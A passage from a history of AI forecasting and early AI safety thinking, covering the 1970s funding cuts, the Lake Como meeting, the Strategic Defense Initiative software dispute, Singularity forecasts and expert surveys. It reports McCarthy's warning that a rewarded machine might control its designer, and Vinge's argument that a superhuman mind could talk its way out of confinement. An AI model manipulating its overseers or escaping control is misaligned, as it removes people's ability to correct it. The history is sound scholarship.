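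His own forecast was right on one point. He reported that people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect, before the end of the century, general systems that could learn from a large store of knowledge, and none appeared by then.

### Disagreement over the size of the cuts

Some histories describe the years after 1973 as the first AI winter, but Nils Nilsson, one of Shakey's builders, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" in his history of the field. Haigh found that SIGART, the main American association for people interested in AI, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, nearly tripling in what should have been the worst years. Its parent computing society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

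SIGART's membership figures do not measure funding, however, and Haigh accepts that the famous ARPA-funded laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers and graduates wrote most of the memoirs, which may have made the winter seem more general than it was. The evidence is consistent with severe cuts to machine translation and British robotics, tighter conditions at a few American centres, and growth almost everywhere else. Danny Hillis remembered even MIT's laboratory, which he visited in 1974, as being in a state of "explosive growth".

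Researchers across the field became less willing to make forecasts. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He knew of no further expert survey on the question until 2005.

### A meeting on Lake Como

No research programme on machine takeover existed for the cuts to end. Michie came closest to starting one. In June 1972 he organised a conference at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, with the support of the Rockefeller Foundation. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the conference from archives. Ten men attended, mostly AI researchers, along with a Scottish banker. Michie put Good's 1965 paper on the reading list.

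They discussed how people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, how automated networks might run a city without regard for human values, and how machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs". They also feared cut-throat international competition. In Nature, Michie listed countermeasures, including audits of computer programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. These would have been a reasonable start to a research agenda.

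Instead, the group signed a statement concluding that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy thought it was too early to speculate. He had considered the danger in some detail, and had warned Michie that a machine rewarded by its designer might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. But he thought current work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous, and that AI would itself help people understand the consequences of their policies. His uncertainty about dates was a weak reason to wait, since his range of estimates included five years.

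Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early, since the participants speculated freely about the future while postponing action. She thinks they were also protecting their funding. In April 1971 Michie planned a meeting entirely about threats, but by the following summer, when he knew Lighthill's report was coming, the agenda also included benefits. The timing suggests that pressure on his budget may have softened the discussion, though Powell does not claim to have proved it.

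Michie then asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence. The banker, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for the idea. Michie tried to arrange a second conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of money and participants.

The critics hardly discussed the concern about takeover, let alone answered it. They did make its premise, a machine as clever as a person, look remote, which probably made the subject more embarrassing to raise. But the researchers best placed to study the danger had chosen to wait even before Lighthill's report was published, at a time when about a quarter of their colleagues still expected such machines within 20 years.

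### Joseph Weizenbaum and the worries that needed no date

Other ethical objections to AI did not depend on a forecast. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, was well known for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. In a 1972 article that Michie also circulated before the conference, he complained that the typical essay on computers and society left it to computer scientists to protect the public. He wanted more attention to side effects and to how computers were affecting people's image of themselves.

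Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question their effect on humanity. He argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist, even if computers could perform them. This argument did not depend on how quickly AI advanced. He also worried about large programs already in use that nobody fully understood.

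Powell notes that Weizenbaum shared several of these concerns with the group at Lake Como, including the fear of incomprehensible programs. Even so, McCarthy criticised Weizenbaum's book in print, and Michie, who was still trying to arrange his second conference, dismissed it as "demagogy".

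## Military computing in the 1980s, when the safety critics were the doubters

The best-known critics of military computing in the 1980s feared that governments would trust machines that weren't capable enough, unlike I. J. Good, who had feared a machine far cleverer than people.

After the cuts of the 1970s, money and confidence returned to AI, but mostly for narrow systems. The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The new optimism was about expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. To build one, a programmer might ask an engineer how she diagnoses a faulty engine, write down her rules, and have a computer apply them to new cases. The most famous, R1, worked out which components each customer's order needed at the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving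 the company an estimated $40 million a year.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum visited Japan and argued, in a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck, that the Japanese were about to dominate AI. He told a committee of Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American programme that followed, other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously.

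The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, was seeking money for that programme. Its director, Robert Cooper, and the head of its computing office, Robert Kahn, had both been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind the United States and on the wrong path. Cooper presented Japan as a threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he later admitted. A leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. President Ronald Reagan signed the budget into law on 8 December 1983.

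Cooper's admission is unusually direct evidence that a forecast helped win funding. But the forecast persuaded the legislators, not the officials who designed the programme, and it did so partly because Japan had already taken markets from American car and electronics makers.

### The three machines that DARPA promised

The plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million and promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" over the coming decade. Kahn wanted to advance computing in general and see what uses emerged. Cooper believed that Congress would pay only for specific machines, so the plan offered three:

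| Machine | What it would do | Computing it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cross up to 50 km of country by itself, at up to 60 km/h, and report on targets | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second (existing systems averaged 2,000 rules, at 50 to 100 a second) |
| Pilot's associate | Take spoken orders, do routine chores and advise a combat pilot | Rules applied perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed |
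| Battle management system | Infer an enemy's intentions and compare plans for an aircraft carrier group | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

The vehicle's vision system would also need a computer at least 250 times as fast as the most powerful conventional ones.

None of these machines needed general human intelligence, and DARPA compared the vehicle's vision to that of lower animals. But DARPA also claimed that methods for mechanising common sense had "solidified". It thought defence against nuclear missiles would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, because people would be too slow.

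To show why the military needed smarter computers, DARPA described a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four, then flew off in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost them all, and engineers took several days to correct the software. DARPA concluded that computers should be more adaptable, but a sceptic could also have concluded that military software fails when an enemy does something its designers did not expect.

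Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had helped develop the SAGE air defence system, reviewed the plan for the Defense Science Board. Both thought AI was less ready than DARPA claimed. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems they could not yet solve. Roland and Shiman note that these criticisms appeared deep in a report on a programme that had already been decided.

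### AI researchers fear a winter

Many AI researchers were nervous too. Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at their 1984 national conference by describing a worst case, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Within five years, Strategic Computing would collapse as its "autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

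The older researchers remembered earlier promises. Roger Schank of Yale recalled a colleague warning him a decade before that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years", he told the audience. "I haven't done them." In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT had told Fortune that when money was scarce, researchers became locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that romantic expectations would again end in disappointment.

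John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had developed R1, was not convinced that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. If they got something useful, he argued, they would learn what the technology could do and try again. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, McDermott named several but admitted that he didn't know how much companies used most of them or how much money they saved.

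The panel mainly discussed a danger to AI research. The exception was Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, who told the researchers to take public fears about unemployment, surveillance and loss of control over one's life seriously, just as people expected physicists to take arms control seriously. The speakers after him returned to funding and the state of the science.

### David Parnas resigns

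Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of discussions among researchers in Palo Alto in 1981, worried about the danger to the public. In a 1984 assessment of the Strategic Computing program, three of its members argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. They therefore opposed letting them make decisions that could have devastating consequences.

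A second military project made the issue more urgent. In March 1983 Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was a plan to shoot down missiles in flight, using computers to coordinate sensors and weapons. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, joined a panel advising on those computers. He resigned on 28 June 1985.

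Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave his reasons in eight short essays. He had no objection to weapons research in general. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In most older kinds of engineering, a small change in conditions causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. In software, a tiny change can have a completely different result.
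2. Testers cannot try every case either. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, which would take almost 36 years to test at a million a second.
3. Programmers therefore make software reliable by trial and error, including in the field. The military flew them out to Navy ships by helicopter, and they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam.
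4. Missile defence would not allow this. Nobody could test the system realistically before a nuclear war, or repair it during one. It would face unfamiliar weapons and decoys while the enemy destroyed unpredictable parts of its network.
5. Better methods would not solve the problem. They reduce errors without eliminating them, and they work best for people who have built similar systems before, which nobody had. Mathematical proofs worked only for small programs. They also show only that a program meets its specification, and the specification might be wrong.
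6. Nobody could therefore have good reason to trust the system.

Parnas expected little help from AI. He called rule-based programming "dangerous" because its developers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed, until nobody could predict what the program would do. When he examined researchers' claims closely, he found that they had built programs that performed spectacularly on a few obvious cases and had left the rest for future work. He had read that even the program for configuring Digital's computers had become a "maintenance nightmare". An expert system also needs an expert to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

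Believing the claims was dangerous because a government that trusted a missile shield might take greater risks in a crisis or neglect other ways of preventing war, and it would discover the mistake during an attack.

### The defenders' reply

The remaining members of the panel, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, answered in December with *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which concluded that the necessary software was feasible with technology that could be developed "within the next several years", if the designers chose the right structure for the whole system.

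The group agreed with Parnas on several points. It accepted that software faced "inflexible limits" in complexity and reliability, and that nobody could test a missile defence at full scale without a war. It also rejected the designs it had seen from contractors, who had planned the sensors and weapons first and left the software for later.

The panel proposed making the parts of the system depend less on one another. Small groups of satellites would fight largely on their own, and the panel estimated that giving up tight coordination in certain tasks would reduce performance by only about 20%. Engineers could then test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. The panel pointed out that the United States already trusted its nuclear missiles on this basis. The country had never fired them all at once, but one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

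This answers Parnas only if the failures are independent. If a defence has three layers and each independently stops 80% of the warheads that reach it, about 8 warheads in 1,000 get through. Adding a 5% chance that a shared software error disables all three layers raises the expected number to about 58. Separate satellites running the same program could easily share such an error, and testing them one at a time might not reveal it.

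The two sides also judged the system by different standards. Parnas asked whether the software could achieve Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear missiles obsolete. The Eastport Study Group set a much lower standard for early versions, which it did not expect to be nearly perfect. It thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed.

John McCarthy made a more theoretical objection in a draft headed *Computing for SDI* (1985), writing that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is a good reply to a claim of absolute impossibility, but Parnas was mostly arguing about what programmers could do in practice. Lin (1985) supported the critics in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, telling readers of Scientific American that reliable software for this purpose might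 be impossible.

Parnas also accused all the panel's members of having a financial interest in the programme's continuation. Some people had told him privately that the software could not be built but that the project would pay for good research. He questioned whether it was honest to take public money on those terms.

### What happened to the machines

In May 1985 the land vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres at a little under 4 km/h, and by 1987 it could find its way around gullies and bushes in open country. But changes in light and shadow made it behave differently from one day to the next. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, one program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. The contractor used much of its staff time and equipment to prepare for the next demonstration,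 which left little for testing new research. The Army showed little interest, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

The pilot's associate never entered service. In a 1988 test, the computing for a 30-minute flight took three hours. That was acceptable at that stage, but its developers later found that it could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would lead.

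By 1987, the Navy's battle management system had cut some planning tasks at Pearl Harbor from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The developers had installed it near the fleet's headquarters and fed it real data, while keeping it isolated from real operations. Officers tried it and reported problems, and the programmers fixed them. Parnas had argued that reliable software needed this kind of trial and repair, and that missile defence could not have it. The system's success is therefore evidence against dismissing all military AI, but it does not weaken his argument about missile defence.

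Parts of Drew McDermott's worst case came true. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s, many expert-system companies failed, and the Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without the intelligent computers it had promised. Strategic Computing had disappeared as a separate programme by 1993, but its work on speech recognition and computer hardware had gone well. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that calling the programme a failure would be misleading.

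Jacky (2023) points out in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, where he introduces his own articles from the period, that the government never built SDI. So nobody found out whether its software would have worked.

### Why a failed forecast helped the critics

Good's warning depended on machines becoming extremely capable, so it seemed less urgent each time a predicted advance failed to arrive on schedule. When the land vehicle fell short, people had more reason to listen to Parnas and CPSR, because their warning depended on machines being less capable than promoters claimed.

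Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* recounts that some academics doubted the plans for Strategic Computing would ever work, while others feared that they would lead to armies of autonomous robots. The program's disappointing results strengthened the doubters' case and made the fear of robot armies look premature.

However, a failed forecast supports only part of the doubters' warning. Unreliable software causes a disaster only if it fails while people are relying on it, and they are less likely to rely on it if they have already seen it fail. The Army, for example, was not going to send the land vehicle into battle after watching it struggle with shadows. The greatest danger comes from a system whose faults stay hidden until someone needs it. Parnas thought missile defence would be such a system because nobody could test it properly.

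It is hard to show that the critics changed any major decision. In early 1986 the SDI's managers agreed that battle management might be the hardest part of the project, and that engineers should design the software together with the rest of the system. But an official study had given similar advice before Parnas resigned. The critics did get the subject into the national press and the profession's main journals. In 1987 Gary Chapman of CPSR and David Bellin published *Computers in Battle*, with chapters on SDI, Strategic Computing and the risk of nuclear war through computer failure.

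Parnas's reputation did not suffer. His CV lists a 1998 award for outstanding research from the software engineering group of the main American computing society, and a 2001 prize from a German association of computer scientists for peace. Bowyer (2002) describes a course module in which computing students study his resignation and the dispute around it as a case in professional ethics.

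## Singularity forecasts and the first organisations for AI safety, 1988 to 2009

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computers would match the human brain in about 2020 or 2030. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later gave dates for the "Singularity", a period of extremely rapid change that they expected once intelligence exceeded today's human level.

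These forecasts brought I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a new audience, mostly outside universities. They also helped inspire the Singularity Institute, which the young writer Eliezer Yudkowsky set up in 2000 to build superintelligence quickly. It later became one of the first organisations to work on AI safety.

### Moravec's calculation

Moravec had already changed his forecast dates several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was working on computer vision and found the laboratory's machine hopelessly slow. He estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations a second, a million times what AI researchers had.

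In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build such a computer in about ten years. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for one, and he expected a supercomputer to reach that power in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, so he asked when ordinary computers would be cheap enough. His early forecasts failed largely because he had overestimated what people would spend.

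Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the later version of his calculation:

1. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions a second.
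3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

That was about a million times the speed of an expensive workstation in the mid-1990s. A millionfold increase requires 20 doublings, which take 20 years if speed doubles every year and 30 years if it doubles every 18 months. Moravec believed the doubling time had recently fallen from 18 months to 12. He expected computers with the power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

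The third step is the weakest. It assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, and Moravec chose the retina because scientists understood it unusually well. In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of nerve cells instead. The 1998 paper gives 100 million cells for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, so scaling by cell count would multiply by only 1,000 and give an answer 100 times smaller. He switched to volume because brain cells tend to be larger than retinal ones.

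But if computers double in speed every year, even an error by a factor of 100 in this step changes the date by less than seven years.

A more serious problem is that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better hardware. At a million instructions a second, a robot could follow a white line, and at 100 million it could follow a road. In an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If it was the typical one, he pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec thought human intuition required a vast store of accumulated knowledge as well as speed.

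The hardware forecast was roughly right. In the early 2020s, gamers could spend one or two thousand dollars on a graphics card that did around 100 trillion simple calculations a second. The claim that hardware drives AI progress has also held up better than many AI researchers expected. In slides from the mid-2010s, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman counted the success of neural networks as evidence for Moravec's view. Selman noted in *Intelligence Explosion* that the main ideas dated from the 1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before they worked well.

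### Kurzweil's optimism and Vinge's alarm

Kurzweil used the same method with a larger estimate of the brain's power, and extended it into a general theory of technological progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people underestimate exponential growth because its early stages look like no growth at all. He predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dated the Singularity to 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines, so he had less reason to fear that machines would take over. Kurzweil (2006) promised readers of *The Futurist* a world in which people combined their skills and personalities with the power of computers.

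The philosopher Nick Bostrom, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, also compared estimates of the brain's processing power with trends in hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

Vinge was much more frightened. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993). A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

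Vinge based his forecast of the Singularity largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single nerve cells did far more computing than this estimate assumed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen if the minority were right. He also expected the software to be difficult, and thought it would probably come only after hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

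Vinge's arguments about control did not depend on these dates. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed physically confining superhuman machines or binding them with rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute that passed for the masters. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

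He thought rules would fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would build machines without them. He expected competition to defeat a legal ban in the same way. He hoped people could still influence how the Singularity began, and he wanted more work on using computers and networks to make people more intelligent. He didn't call for research on control or for less funding for AI.

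### Bill Joy and the call to stop

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a far larger audience in April 2000 with a *Wired* article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in 1998. He had long assumed that computer chips would stop improving at their usual rate around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics had persuaded him that the trend could continue. He calculated that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to achieve what Kurzweil and Moravec had described.

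Joy's account is unusually good evidence that forecasts changed a prominent person's view of the danger, because he named the people and the reasoning that changed his mind. He was equally worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which, like robotics, might produce things that could copy themselves. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research, while Yudkowsky, who was 20 when the article appeared, was planning to do almost the opposite.

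### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was then more afraid of nanotechnology than of AI. He guessed that machines that could build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010, and thought it virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse them. He wanted a superintelligence to exist first because it might be able to prevent the catastrophe. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself.

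He aimed to finish the project by 2010, or preferably 2005. He explained that this was the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, not the most likely date. His forecast for nanotechnology therefore determined how urgently he wanted to develop AI. He also wrote that supporters should be prepared to oppose or evade AI regulation.

The plan was for a nonprofit with one or two full-time developers, growing to a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor or grants. Yudkowsky hoped that most of the money would eventually come from Silicon Valley millionaires. The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, and in 2006 the investor Peter Thiel offered it $100,000 in matching funds.

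Yudkowsky also gave dates in mailing-list messages. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, estimated how long other AI researchers would take without him in charge, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, gave a range for the Singularity. His main forecasts and targets were:

| Written | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Dangerous nanotechnology | No later than 2010 |
| 1999 | Superhuman AI, if he was not running the project | 2020 |
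| 1999–2000 | Target for his own project | 2010, preferably 2005 |
| 2001 | The institute's AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably about 2008 or 2010 |
| 2002 | Singularity | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 |

The institute missed all of its dates. The 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later said that his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until the Singularity seemed unlikely to happen outside it.

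The institute turned to safety gradually. In the 1999 plan, Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could decide for itself what to do next. Over the following years he came to believe that giving such a machine the right aims was essential and very difficult. But he didn't immediately abandon the idea of building one, and in 2005 he was still describing the brilliant programmers he would need.

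The dates also became vaguer. By 2004 the institute was promising smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades", in a description of itself reproduced in the blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004). It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. A staff member who joined in those later years recalled that MIRI usually argued that alignment might take so long to solve that people should start decades in advance, without assuming that AGI was close.

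Yudkowsky now tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a 2021 essay he made fun of his 1999 predictions and noted that he had put no probabilities on them. By then he considered naming particular years a harmful habit of thought.

### How much the early errors should count

In 2022 Yudkowsky was arguing publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. That June the researcher Ben Garfinkel objected to the weight people gave this estimate. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that Yudkowsky's record showed a tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence.

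Nanotechnology had not killed everyone by 2010, and the institute had not built AGI. Garfinkel added later examples that he admitted were more disputable. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, for instance, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power discovering a few deep insights and writing a program that could improve itself. AI has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

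Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions, and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He also took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages. He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this question more than to anyone else who was smart and had thought about it for a long time.

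Some of the replies were angry. One commenter compared the exercise to digging up someone's old school essays and pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned the early work many times. Garfinkel answered that few teenagers conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and found an organisation in response. He also thought the old forecast closely resembled the new one. This fairly answers the comparison with school essays, but two related predictions from one person's youth are a small sample for judging his beliefs at 42.

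The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but objected that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that such people are most useful for showing others which ideas to take seriously. He suggested correcting for the overconfidence but still giving Yudkowsky's outlook considerable weight.

Ngo illustrated this with a project that is valuable only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% chance and Ngo gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. The project then looks about twice as good as on Ngo's view alone, and he thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field. Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) developed this into a general proposal to weigh the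 policies favoured under different worldviews, instead of averaging probabilities across worldviews.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that some decisions are much more sensitive than this. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If that is right, preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. If the chance of doom is 50%, preventing the pandemic matters in half of all futures. A funder choosing between pandemic prevention and AI safety would therefore care a great deal about which number to believe.

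Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly supported its claim about deference, and that he should have either defended the claim or presented his examples simply as evidence. The examples are good evidence against relying on Yudkowsky's dates and probabilities, but much weaker evidence against his claim that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would be dangerous, which he adopted after making the two clearest mistakes.

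### The AAAI panel

Academic AI researchers examined these worries formally in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were not members.

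After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering genes. But the chairs stressed that the biologists had faced urgent new developments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

Futurist forecasts were part of the reason for the AAAI panel's study. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties about AI's long-term future. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view. They added that some panel members thought people outside the field felt a sense of urgency, and they mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film based on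 it.

The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and large-scale loss of control. One of its subgroups suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The chairs did not give detailed reasons for this confidence. The panel still saw value in research to understand and verify how complex systems behave, and some members wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was.

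The nearer problems it preferred included building AI that protected people's privacy, explained its reasoning and handed control back to people smoothly. It also discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, including in medicine or weapons targeting, and what it would mean for machines to display emotions they did not have. It worried that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to build malicious software that studied its victims and acted in secret.

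*The New York Times* covered the study in July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", almost the reverse of the panel's main conclusion.

### Why academic AI kept its distance

The futurists' involvement probably made AI researchers less willing to take loss of control seriously. Selman recalled that the panel saw no great urgency, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". AI researchers were also sensitive about their reputation. Drew McDermott had written in 1976, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that the field had always been on the border of respectability and "therefore on the border of crackpottery".

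But academics neglected the subject even before the Singularity forecasts. In the 1970s, Donald Michie failed to win support for studying it, and in 2009 most of the panel still seemed to share McCarthy's 1970s view that AI was too primitive to be dangerous.

Selman's account of what happened next also suggests that the state of the technology mattered more. About five years after the panel met, he found that many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Kurzweil had not withdrawn his dates and was as closely associated with the subject as ever, but researchers now had systems that made rapid progress believable.

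The lack of dangerous systems to study isn't a complete explanation either. The panel knew of no malicious software that used AI in the way it feared, but it still recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". It probably treated superintelligence differently because few of its members could see how existing methods would lead to it, whereas they could easily imagine those methods leading to such software.

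The futurists also kept discussing loss of control when few academics would, and public interest in their forecasts helped prompt the panel. The panel's 2008–09 study in turn led to a longer project, according to *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). By then, according to Selman, more AI researchers thought human-level AI was approaching, but they had not agreed on what to do about it. He proposed research on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate programs to monitor it while it ran.

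## Forecasts as probabilities and the first large safety grants, 2009 to 2022

Most earlier forecasters had named a single date for human-level AI, or a range of years without probabilities. Around 2010, some forecasters began to publish probabilities, so a funder could act on a forecast without believing that advanced AI would probably arrive soon.

In December 2009 Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, wrote on his blog that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for about ten years. When he assigned probabilities to other years, 2025 was still the most likely, but his average date was 2028 because he gave the 2030s a substantial chance. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind the next year. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, whose interviews with researchers supplied many of the forecasts that Muehlhauser later studied, asked Legg by what years he thought human-level machine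 intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

A forecast given as probabilities is hard to prove wrong. Human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2018, but Legg had considered that outcome 90% likely. Probabilities also draw attention to early possibilities. A 10% chance within seven years is a reason to start preparing, even for someone who may have decided to wait after hearing only "2028".

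### Asking the experts

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They published the results as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Two groups had attended conferences on AGI or the theory of AI, one was the Greek AI association, and the last was the 100 most cited researchers in the field. About 31% of those invited replied, 170 people in all. Their median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Many had attended an AGI conference, so they probably expected such machines sooner than most AI researchers did. The 29 highly cited researchers who replied gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance.

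For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues reduced this problem by writing to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of those contacted, 352 people (21%) replied. The survey also set a higher standard, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061.

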